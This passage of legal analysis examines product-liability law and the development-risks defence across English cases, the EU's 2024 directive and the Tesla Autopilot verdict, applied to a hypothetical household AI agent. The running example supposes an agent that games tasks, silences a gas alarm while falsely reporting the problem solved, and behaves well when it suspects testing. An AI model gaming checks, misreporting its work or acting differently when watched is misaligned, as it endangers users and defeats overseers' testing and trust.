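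The Federal Court of Australia also excused a producer, in *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2000), where oysters had given people hepatitis A. The general risk from oysters was known, but no one could have detected the virus in the particular oysters on sale. The Australian statute refers to discovering "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss, which points more clearly to the individual oyster than the European wording does. Burton was not convinced that the Australian judges had heard the argument made to him. Professor Jane Stapleton had written that the European defence seemed to cover well-known risks such as hepatitis in donated blood, but Burton thought most of the scholars he had read agreed with his conclusions.

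### A bag of blood and a copy of a model

Burton relied partly on a distinction between standard products, which are as their producer intended, and non-standard products, which are bad units in a good series. The one infected bag in a hundred was non-standard, while the other 99 would do their job without hurting anyone. The Authority argued that all blood was alike because every bag carried the risk, but Burton dismissed this as a "very philosophical" approach.

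The argument that failed for blood is true of the home agent. At a 1% infection rate, if 100 patients each receive one bag, on average 99 get clean blood. If 100 households each give the agent 1,000 tasks a year and it games 3% of them, every household will have about 30 gamed tasks, so no household has an unaffected copy. Under Burton's test, a product is standard if the whole series shares the harmful characteristic, even if the company did not want it.

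A claimant might answer that the unit to compare is each run of the agent, not each copy. On this view, each task is like a bag of blood, and the 3 bad tasks in 100 depart from the 97 that went as the company intended. The argument is more attractive when the company runs the agent on its own servers and delivers each result separately. Still, it stretches the idea of a product. A car whose brakes fail on one journey in a thousand is a badly designed car, and few people would treat each journey as a separate product.

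If the agent is a standard product, the blood case helps the claimant less. Burton said that a decision about a non-standard product is usually straightforward, but accepted that standard products would be harder. For these, he said, a court should consider the foreseeable use, the price, how the producer presents the product and comparable products on the market, but should still ignore what the producer could have done differently. He was deciding a case about non-standard products, so his remarks about standard ones do not bind other judges.

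The difference between blood and software helps the claimant, however, when the company relies on Article 7(e). The Authority could say that it had not found the defect in the bag that caused the harm. The home-agent company found the defect when it measured the 3% rate, and every copy it sold had that defect. The company just could not predict when the defect would cause harm. The Authority's defence failed even though it did not know which bags were infected, so the company's defence should fail too.

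### The hip cases

Two later English judges thought Burton had gone too far in excluding avoidability. In *Wilkes v DePuy International Ltd* (2016), the steel stem of a man's artificial hip had broken about three years after surgery. Mr Justice Hickinbottom called Burton's judgment "monumental" (quoted in vLex's *A v National Blood Authority and Another (No. 1)* (2001)) but disagreed with important parts of it. He reasoned that safety is always relative, since no implant or medicine is free of risk. A court can hardly decide what safety people are entitled to expect without considering benefits as well as risks. He thought that how easily a producer could have removed or reduced a risk may, in a suitable case, be one of the circumstances a court considers. He also saw no need to distinguish between standard and non-standard products, a distinction that does not appear in the directive. He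 held that the hip was not defective.

Mrs Justice Andrews took a similar approach in *Gee v DePuy International Ltd* (2018), a claim by about 300 people with metal-on-metal hips. These implants shed tiny metal particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients. The claimants argued that this tendency was itself a defect. Andrews disagreed, because all artificial hips shed some debris and any of them may eventually need replacing. She asked whether the metal hips were worse than the established hips surgeons would otherwise have used, and found that the claimants had not proved that they were. She judged how safe people could expect the product to be when it came on to the market, but allowed evidence from any time up to the trial to show how safe it had been.

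*Gee* is probably the most useful English case for an AI developer, because it concerned a tendency that every unit shared. The home-agent company could argue that all current agents game checks to some extent, so the tendency is a defect only if its own agent does this unusually often. The resident would reply that Andrews compared the hips with established alternatives, not just with other metal ones. The established alternative to a home agent is an ordinary gas detector, which keeps sounding until somebody deals with the gas.

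This approach would admit evidence that nobody can cure reward hacking, but also evidence that the company could have denied the agent access to the alarm. The resident might therefore do better under *Wilkes* than under Burton's rule. The approach would help the company more if the harm came from the agent's core work, where no simple restriction would have helped. For example, an agent that only writes software might game a test, and the faulty program might later injure someone. Denying that agent access to alarms would not have prevented the injury.

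Both hip cases concerned the meaning of "defective", not the development-risks defence. A developer in England can therefore cite them to argue that an unavoidable tendency did not make its model defective. If that argument fails, the defence is still unavailable on Burton's reading of Article 7(e), because the tendency was known. All three judgments come from the High Court, so the later two did not overrule the first.

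### The review of British law

Britain has kept the 1987 Act since leaving the European Union and has not adopted the 2024 directive that replaces the 1985 one. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, opened a review of the Act with its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). It will consider, among other things, whether the definition of "product" should include software. The law firm Freshfields noted that the review would also consider whether to change the development-risks defence for technologies that their makers update repeatedly. The answer would affect any AI developer that can retrain a model after supplying it.

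The Law Commission published its provisional proposals on 8 October 2026 and is taking responses until 14 January 2027. According to its *Product liability*, it would treat AI systems as products however they are supplied, and would keep the existing defences but adapt them to digital products. It also proposes a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect, which would let Parliament choose between Burton's approach and that of the hip cases. Where a claimant has exceptional difficulty getting evidence, a court could presume a defect unless the producer disproved it.

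The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. The government has separately promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) described this as a potentially landmark shift. In the meantime, someone in Britain injured by a purely digital agent may first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product.

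## The European Union's 2024 directive applied to an AI model

The judgments on infected blood and artificial hips interpreted a 1985 directive that does not mention software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The new directive keeps the development-risks defence in slightly different words, but an AI developer could hardly use it for a tendency that researchers already know about. An injured person's claim over a model is more likely to fail for other reasons, such as the kind of loss they suffered or the date the model went on sale.

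Suppose the home-agent company starts selling its agent in an EU country in January 2027, and the gas poisons the resident that December.

### Who can claim, and for what

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. The directive's recitals, which are numbered introductory paragraphs, help judges interpret the articles but do not override them. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. The home-agent company therefore could not escape the directive by calling its agent a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT in California.

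The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The company might argue that the agent's false report that it had solved the problem was only information. But the agent also silenced the detector, and the recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". The company's argument would be stronger for a chatbot that only told the resident to ignore the alarm.

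A firm that buys a model and sells the agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The resident could sue both that firm and the model's developer, because Article 8 also covers the makers of defective components. The developer would have one defence that the firm lacks, because Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker that proves the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer could argue that the defect came from the firm's decision to give the model control of a gas detector. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the resident can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

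Under Article 5, only a "natural person", meaning a human being, can suffer compensable damage. A guest who never bought the agent could claim, but a hotel company that had to close its rooms could not. Article 6 limits the kinds of damage. Suppose the faulty boiler also started a fire:

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Poisoning, or a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
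| A laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
| Tools used only for work | No |
| Family photographs with no backup | Yes |
| Work files on the same laptop | No |
| Money lost because the agent falsely reported paying a bill | No |

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's guide to the new rules, notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage has gone. Most reward hacking will still fall outside the directive. The agent games about 30 tasks a year in each household, and in nearly all of them the resident will lose time or money but nobody will be injured. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries, but not for lost money. Article 2 leaves other national claims intact, so the customer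 could still sue for breach of contract or, where national law allows, negligence.

### Whether the agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. As before, the standard is what the public at large may expect, and the court must consider all the circumstances. The new list of circumstances includes the effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and any ability to keep learning after sale. Recital 32 gives the example of a smart home, which is almost exactly the home agent's situation.

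Recital 32 also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is the sentence most damaging to AI developers. It concerns products that change after sale, whereas the home agent acquired its tendency in training. But the case for liability is surely no weaker when the company measured the tendency before selling the product.

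For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. This applies to the gas detector, but it applies to the agent only if the company advertised it as looking after the household's safety. The resident might also have a claim against the detector's maker for letting outside software silence the alarm while gas was still present. That claim would not help the home-agent company, because under Article 13 a court may not reduce one party's liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm.

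The court may reduce the award if the resident was at fault, and the company would stress that the resident asked to have the warning cleared. This argument is weak because Recital 31 treats foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they are not concentrating, as part of ordinary use.

Under the same recital, warnings cannot be enough "to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Comment k differs sharply, because it makes a proper warning one of the conditions that protect the maker. Publishing the 3% figure would not protect the company from liability in Europe. Labelling is still one of the circumstances in Article 7, so a court might give some weight to a notice that the agent is unsuitable for homes with gas boilers, but probably less if the company went on connecting the agent to gas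 boilers.

The company could not rely on its terms of use either. Article 15 prohibits any contract term or national law that excludes or limits liability to the injured person, and recital 56 rules out financial caps.

The directive's articles and recitals do not settle whether a court may consider that nobody could have made the product safer. Mr Justice Burton and the judges in the hip cases disagreed on this issue. Izquierdo Grau reports in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* that some scholars would judge AI by risk and utility, because users' expectations of it may be illusory. The legislators kept the expectations test, but the phrase "all circumstances" is broad enough for the company to argue that nobody could have made the product safer. If a court accepted that this was relevant, the resident could presumably point to the boiler cut-off in reply.

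Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or appears later, so the resident could not win just by showing that the company's next agent gamed only 1% of tasks.

However, one household's victory against the company could help all the others. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective, without examining it individually, if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every copy of the agent runs the same model.

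### Evidence and presumptions

The resident must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. According to recital 42, the company may have to compile documents that do not yet exist. The resident could ask for the agent's log from the night of the poisoning, its failure rate on safety alarms, and records of which remedies for reward hacking the company had tried.

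Article 10 adds several presumptions that the company can rebut. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The resident would argue that an agent that silences a gas alarm and leaves the boiler running has failed just as plainly. The company would reply that the agent followed its instructions, since the resident wanted the warning cleared and it was. The resident has the better argument, because hardly anyone would mean the request that way. But the recital justifies the presumption of defectiveness by saying that nobody disputes the defect in such cases, and the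 company would dispute this one. A less direct failure would not qualify. If an agent gamed a software test and the faulty program injured a patient months later, the malfunction would not be obvious.

A claimant in that position could rely on Article 10(4), which applies where technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal role. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

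Causation should be easier to prove in the carbon-monoxide case. Once the resident has established the defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect, and gas poisoning is a typical result of silencing a gas detector. The company could rebut this presumption by proving, for example, that the detector had broken down before the agent silenced it. Proof that no developer can eliminate reward hacking has no bearing on causation. It would help to rebut a presumed defect only if the court accepted that an unavoidable danger lowers the level of safety the public may expect.

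### Why the defence depends on discovery

To use the development-risks defence in Article 11(1)(e), the company must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Recital 52 defines that knowledge as the most advanced level accessible, regardless of what the company knew. This follows the European Court of Justice's 1997 reading of Article 7(e) of the previous directive.

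The test is whether anyone could have found the defect. Neither the article nor the recital mentions whether anyone could have removed it, what removal would have cost or whether a safer design existed. The rest of Article 11 supports this literal reading. Article 11(1)(d) exempts a manufacturer whose product is defective because it complied with legal requirements. The legislators therefore provided for one kind of unavoidable defect, but they added no exemption for defects that no one had the scientific knowledge to remove.

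The distinction also has a practical basis. A company that has discovered a danger it cannot fix can still warn people, restrict the product, set money aside or decide against selling it, none of which it can do about a danger it cannot discover.

### The developer's best reply

The company's best reply is that researchers knew about the general tendency, but nobody could have discovered this particular failure. Whether that works depends on how narrowly the court describes the defect.

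The narrowest description of the defect is that the agent would silence this detector on this particular night. Burton rejected a similar argument about the particular bag of blood because it would have protected producers from known risks. The description also fits the new text badly, because Article 7 defines defectiveness as a lack of safety in the product. The agent lacked that safety from the day it went on sale, and the poisoning is the damage that resulted.

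A more plausible description is that the agent tends to silence safety alarms. The issue is whether this tendency could have been discovered, even if the company never tested for it and says that a 3% average over all tasks did not reveal it. If the agent silences 3% of real gas alarms without fixing the cause, 100 simulated alarms give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If it does so only once in 3,000 alarms, the company needs about 9,000 simulations for the same chance, which is still manageable for software that can run many tests at once.

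The company's reply is stronger if the agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Even 9,000 simulations without misbehaviour would then prove little, and the company could argue that no available method would have exposed the problem. However, published research already shows that models often suspect they are being tested, so an expert would not have accepted those results without question.

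Ordinary use would also have revealed the problem. Under the earlier assumptions for a million households, the agent would silence about 300 real gas alarms a year, nearly one a day. The company could find these cases by comparing the agent's reports with the detectors' readings. At best, the defence might cover people poisoned in the first days or weeks after launch, but the resident was poisoned eleven months after launch.

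The defence could still help a developer whose model injured people through behaviour that no researcher had anticipated. Recital 32 suggests that such a model would be defective, but the recital explains Article 7 and does not abolish the exemption in Article 11. A developer could fairly argue that legislators meant the defence to apply sometimes, since they kept it when they extended the law to AI. The developer would have to prove that the behaviour was new in kind, and disclosure of its internal test results could undermine that claim.

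### How updates extend the relevant period

Under the 1985 directive, the court considered what anyone could have known when the product went on the market. The new defence also refers to the period when the product was "within the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else. The home-agent company runs its agent on its own servers and can change it at any time, so it still has control when the resident is poisoned.

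Suppose the agent went on sale in January 2027, researchers published proof in June that household agents silence gas alarms, and the resident was poisoned in December. If the court considers only what was known in January, the company can at least argue that the danger was undiscoverable. If the court considers the whole period in which the company controlled the agent, that argument fails from June onwards and so does not cover the poisoning.

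Article 11(1)(e) joins the two periods with "or", so a company might claim that it can choose the earlier one. Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which favours the resident. The German government took the same view in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament in February. If the manufacturer has kept control of the product, the bill sets the relevant moment as when the product leaves its control. Izquierdo Grau goes further, concluding from the Commission's 2022 proposal that a manufacturer cannot use the defence at all while it controls the product. That seems too strong, since a defect may remain undiscoverable throughout that period.

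In Europe, this largely removes the difficulty with the American drug cases, in which courts judge a maker only by what was known at the time of distribution. A European developer that learns of the danger in June and leaves the agent connected to gas detectors cannot defend itself by showing that it did not know of the danger in January.

A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. Article 11(2) withdraws this exemption if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update in March made the agent more likely to silence alarms, the company would be liable for the result. An update that removed the agent's access to gas detectors would have kept the resident safe, even if, as the company might object, nobody knows how to write one that stops reward hacking.

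### Models already on sale

The old directive still governs products placed on the market up to 8 December 2026, including every AI model already on sale in the Union by then. This is a serious limit, because someone injured by one of those models in 2028 may first have to argue that software is a product, and will not be able to rely on the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

An update can bring an old model under the new directive if the update is a "substantial modification". Courts must first apply any threshold for such modifications in product safety law. If there is none, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing hazard or increase the risk. According to recital 40, the modified product then counts as newly supplied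 on the date of the change. The same applies if an AI system changes substantially through continuous learning.

An update that gave a shopping agent control of boilers and gas alarms would probably qualify as a substantial modification. A patch that only reduced cheating would not, because it would create no new danger. The case is harder when a company replaces the model behind its agent with a more capable one but keeps the product's name, because the company would probably say it had planned such upgrades from the start.

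The directive also does not specify when a model that runs on the company's servers counts as placed on the market. If an agent launched in November 2026 and a customer subscribed in February 2027, the company would argue that it had placed the product on the market in November, while the customer would argue that the subscription was a new supply. Courts will have to decide, and their answer could determine which law covers many users.

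Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### National laws in December 2026

The directive requires all 27 member states to put its rules into national law by 9 December 2026, but many will be late. With less than four months to go, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress.

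Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a new act on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), but it would not take effect until 1 January 2027.

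The delays matter because a directive binds governments, and individuals generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that has not yet passed its new law, the resident would have to rely on the old law, although national courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

Member states may not generally depart from the directive, but Article 18 lets them restrict the development-risks defence. A state can keep an existing restriction if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can introduce a new one only for specific categories of product, and only if the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. The main departures so far are:

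| Country | Development-risks defence |
|---|---|
| Finland | Excluded, as under its previous law |
| Hungary | Kept, but limited for medicines used as instructed |
| Germany | Kept, except for genetic engineering products |

In Finland, the home-agent company could not use its best defence, because it would not be exempt from liability even for a defect that nobody could have discovered. The Hungarian and German exceptions do not affect AI models. The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts kept the development-risk defence, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Luxembourg, which excluded the defence under the 1985 directive, was among the five countries with no known progress in Lanphear and colleagues' count.

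Finland and Sweden also dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of Article 10(4), so a claimant there might get a presumption of defect by showing that the defect is difficult, rather than excessively difficult, to prove. As Lanphear and colleagues point out, the directive does not expressly allow this change, and courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. In the meantime, claimants who can choose where to sue may prefer Finland or Sweden.

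Northern Ireland will also adopt the directive under the Belfast Agreement, though Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there in June. Residents of Belfast and London could then have different rights.

### Whether Europe should keep the defence

The main argument for the defence is that it protects innovation. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, studied the defence's economic effects for the European Commission in 2004 and concluded that it helped to balance companies' incentives to innovate against consumers' interests. Insurance against unforeseeable risks is expensive, as an advisory committee had warned in 1979.

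The innovation argument is much weaker for known dangers, because a company can estimate their cost. If the home agent exposed 300 of a million households to gas each year, and every one of them claimed €100,000, the company could cover the claims by charging each household €30 more a year. The expense might persuade the company to fit a cut-off circuit, but it would be unlikely to stop the sale of home agents. The argument therefore supports a defence for undiscoverable defects, but not for defects that a company knows about and cannot cure.

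In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission on new technologies recommended that the defence not apply where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. Under that rule, a developer that knew its model could behave in unexpected ways would be liable even if nobody could have discovered the particular behaviour in advance. This would defeat the home-agent company's best reply, but it could leave AI developers with almost no defence, since nearly all of them know that their models sometimes behave unexpectedly.

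Article 11 does not include the expert group's rule. According to Izquierdo Grau, most respondents to the Commission's consultation had opposed deleting the defence. The Commission's 2022 proposal kept the defence and would have stopped member states from excluding it, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to let them exclude it. Article 18 reflects the Council's position. A state could use Article 18 to remove the defence for AI products alone. Izquierdo Grau considered this option essential but warned that it could lead to unequal treatment across Europe.

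Izquierdo Grau thinks the defence suits medicines and food but fits AI badly. He argues that machine translation has made foreign research easier to find, so fewer defects are undiscoverable, and that manufacturers can update their products as new risks emerge. He also argues that an AI system's decisions are more predictable than they seem, because they depend on data. A self-driving car, for example, uses data from its whole fleet.

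Izquierdo Grau's point about data is the least convincing, because developers of reward-hacking models have plenty of data and still cannot predict which task will go wrong. But he also argues that unpredictability is an inherent risk of products with AI and so cannot count as an unknown one. That argument is enough to rule out the defence for the home agent. His case for confining the defence to medicines and food is weaker, since a model could still cause harm in a way that nobody could have discovered.

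The wider debate reopened in October 2026, when members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring back rules like those in the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal the Commission had earlier withdrawn. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for the home agent, but the 2024 directive already imposes strict liability for physical injuries of that kind.

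New legislation would make more difference to harm the directive does not cover, such as financial loss and damage to businesses. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed calls for legislation to recent incidents involving AI agents, including harm during testing before commercial release. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity". It is unclear whether a developer's own safety test would count.

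## Tesla's Autopilot: a state-of-the-art argument before a jury

No court has yet applied the 2024 directive to an AI model, but an American jury has heard a similar argument about an automated car. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Miami, Tesla argued that no car could have prevented a 2019 crash that killed a woman and injured her boyfriend. The boyfriend and the woman's estate, who had sued Tesla, replied that it could have kept its software off unsuitable roads and monitored drivers more closely. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and the company has appealed.

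### The crash and the known limits

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

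In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the case in the federal trial court, set out the evidence and decided which claims could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them. McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds to react.

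The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads, and warned against using it where there might be pedestrians. Tesla still let drivers activate it on roads like Card Sound Road.

Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel. After three warnings, it locked them out for the rest of the drive. It locked McGee out 23 times in three months. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On average, he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes. Tesla recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use.

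The US National Transportation Safety Board had already addressed both weaknesses after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. In 2017 it recommended that carmakers limit such systems "to those conditions for which they were designed" and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The board cannot order carmakers to act, and Tesla, one of the six that received the recommendations, did not respond.

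Tesla said that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-safety regulator, ultimately rejected these recommendations. But the regulator's letter dates from June 2020, more than a year after the crash, so it cannot have influenced what Tesla did in 2019. Years after the crash, the regulator concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, but such a late finding is weak evidence of what Tesla should have known in 2019.

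### What Florida's statute requires

In Florida, a claimant can prove a design defect under either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Contrary to the general rule, the state's Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that claimants need not show an alternative design.

Florida's legislature passed section 768.1257 of the state's statutes in 1999. In design claims against manufacturers, it requires the jury to consider "the state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge and other circumstances" at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury (Florida Senate, *State-of-the-art defense for products liability*, 2025).

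The Florida statute's heading calls it a defence, but its text only requires the jury to consider evidence of the state of the art. A Florida jury can accept that a product matched the best knowledge of its day and still find it defective. In New Jersey, by contrast, the lack of a feasible alternative normally ends the case. The Florida statute also does not cover claims about warnings.

The state-of-the-art rule mainly limits hindsight. McGee's car was only months old when it crashed, so it hardly mattered whether the car was judged by the standards of its manufacture date or the crash date. But the trial came six years later, and jurors might have judged a 2019 car by what newer cars could do. NetChoice, a trade association that supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the award improperly rests on current industry standards. That criticism is hard to apply to the claim about unsuitable roads,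 because the safety board's recommendation and a rival's restricted system both existed before the crash.

### What no car could do

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) wrote that in 2019 "no vehicle—anywhere in the world" could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness. The argument is strongest on braking. Tesla had designed its emergency braking and collision warnings to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of 2019, and none could have avoided the crash. One of the claimants' experts agreed that no car with comparable driver assistance could have stopped at the stop sign by itself.

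Tesla also explained that its car detected the Tahoe without braking because the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. Connecting it could have made cars brake for obstacles that were not there and cause other crashes. An AI developer faces a similar difficulty with a monitor that catches some cheating but would also block honest work.

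Before the trial, Bloom held that the claimants did not have to name another car that would have stopped. They could win by showing that an ordinary consumer would have expected the Tesla to brake or sound a warning in time. After the verdict, Tesla argued that ordinary consumers do not expect a car to do something that no car can do.

That reply is weaker when the maker has encouraged higher expectations. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was confident that its radar would detect "anything large, or metallic" and start braking. McGee had not heard such statements, and Tesla objected that many of those shown to the jury were about future cars. Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general because the consumer-expectations test covers what ordinary consumers expect, not just what McGee expected. An AI company that advertises that its agent can run a home safely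 could likewise be held to a standard that nobody is able to meet.

### Suitable roads and attentive drivers

The claimants' best answer was geofencing, which means disabling Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and does not depend on better braking. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, said Tesla could have done this. The car's navigation system could identify the type of road and its curves, and Autosteer already had an "Unavailable" setting. Autosteer also would not engage if the driver's seatbelt was unfastened or the speed was above 90 mph. Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads.

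Moore also proposed locking drivers out for a week after repeated warnings. He could not be certain that McGee would have been locked out on the day of the crash, since a longer lockout would have changed the timing of later ones. But he thought McGee, who used Autopilot for at least 84% of his driving time, would have paid more attention to avoid losing it for a week. Tesla later introduced a week-long suspension. Extending a lockout from one drive to a week required no scientific advance, so section 768.1257 gave Tesla little help on this point.

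The claimants said they were not asking for "a perfect car", only "a far less deadly one". Tesla replied that of more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only one used geofencing and only four monitored drivers with cameras. This is evidence of industry custom, not of what was technically possible. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the tug owner was liable even though only one line had supplied its tugs with radios.

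Tesla had a better objection to the comparison with Cadillac. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had to decide carefully where that was safe. Tesla's system required hands on the wheel and followed lane markings instead of maps. Tesla argued that the claimants never showed that geofencing would make driving safer overall, and that it would have deprived careful drivers of a useful aid. That would normally be a serious point under the risk-benefit test, but Tesla had weakened it by telling drivers in its own manual not to use Autosteer on the kind of road at issue.

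### The driver's fault

Causation was the most difficult issue for the claimants. McGee knew the junction, admitted that he was responsible for the car, and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla said his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. The claimants' experts conceded that geofencing would not have stopped him from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

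Bloom ruled that the claimants did not have to prove with certainty that Autopilot caused the crash. A crash can have more than one cause, and a jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. McGee testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

Tesla said it had no duty to warn McGee that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger, relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, was less obvious. The name "Autopilot" could suggest that the car was able to drive itself, and 47 of 675 drivers in a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany believed it was.

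The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death. Bloom therefore treated them as instructions, not adequate warnings. The manual mentioned death, but McGee had not read it. In Florida that usually defeats a warning claim, unless the maker is to blame for the user not reading the warning. The manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and an expert said the warnings were hard to find there, so Bloom left the question to the jury.

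### The verdict and the appeal

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). McGee was not a defendant, and the verdict did not require him to pay the rest. He had already settled with the claimants, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Under the European Union's 2024 directive, McGee's fault could not have reduced Tesla's liability to the claimants.

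The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Bloom had let the jury consider them because jurors could reasonably find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life", as Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla argued that its conduct fell far short of that standard, and that a Florida appeal court had rejected punitive damages on a nearly identical record in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025).

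Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

In July 2026 several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to its summary in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Florida's attorney general, whose state has also sued OpenAI, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total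 to about $170 million.

A jury verdict is not a precedent, and this one is hard to interpret. The jurors heard three theories of defective design and a claim about warnings, and Tesla says there is no way to tell which the jury accepted. The jurors may have agreed that no car could have braked in time but still blamed Tesla for allowing drivers to use Autopilot on that road.

The jury also heard that Tesla had mishandled crash data, and Tesla says this unfairly turned the jury against it. One of the claimants' experts told reporters that the jury had awarded the $200 million in punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla denies any cover-up, but Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the data. The $200 million is therefore a poor guide to what a developer might have to pay in damages over its model's design.

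### From a car to an agent

Bloom's pre-trial order does not bind other judges, but it may be more useful than the verdict to someone injured by an AI agent because it gives legal reasons. She rejected the claimants' suggestion that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. She held that in Florida a manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular unit, not a flaw throughout a product line. Under this approach, the resident would have to prove a design defect.

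The argument for restricting use applies well to the home-agent company. Tesla's car could detect what kind of road it was on, and the company can similarly identify gas detectors in its software and block the agent's commands to them. If the company told customers not to use the agent for alarms but still let the agent control them, it would repeat the gap between Tesla's manual and its software.

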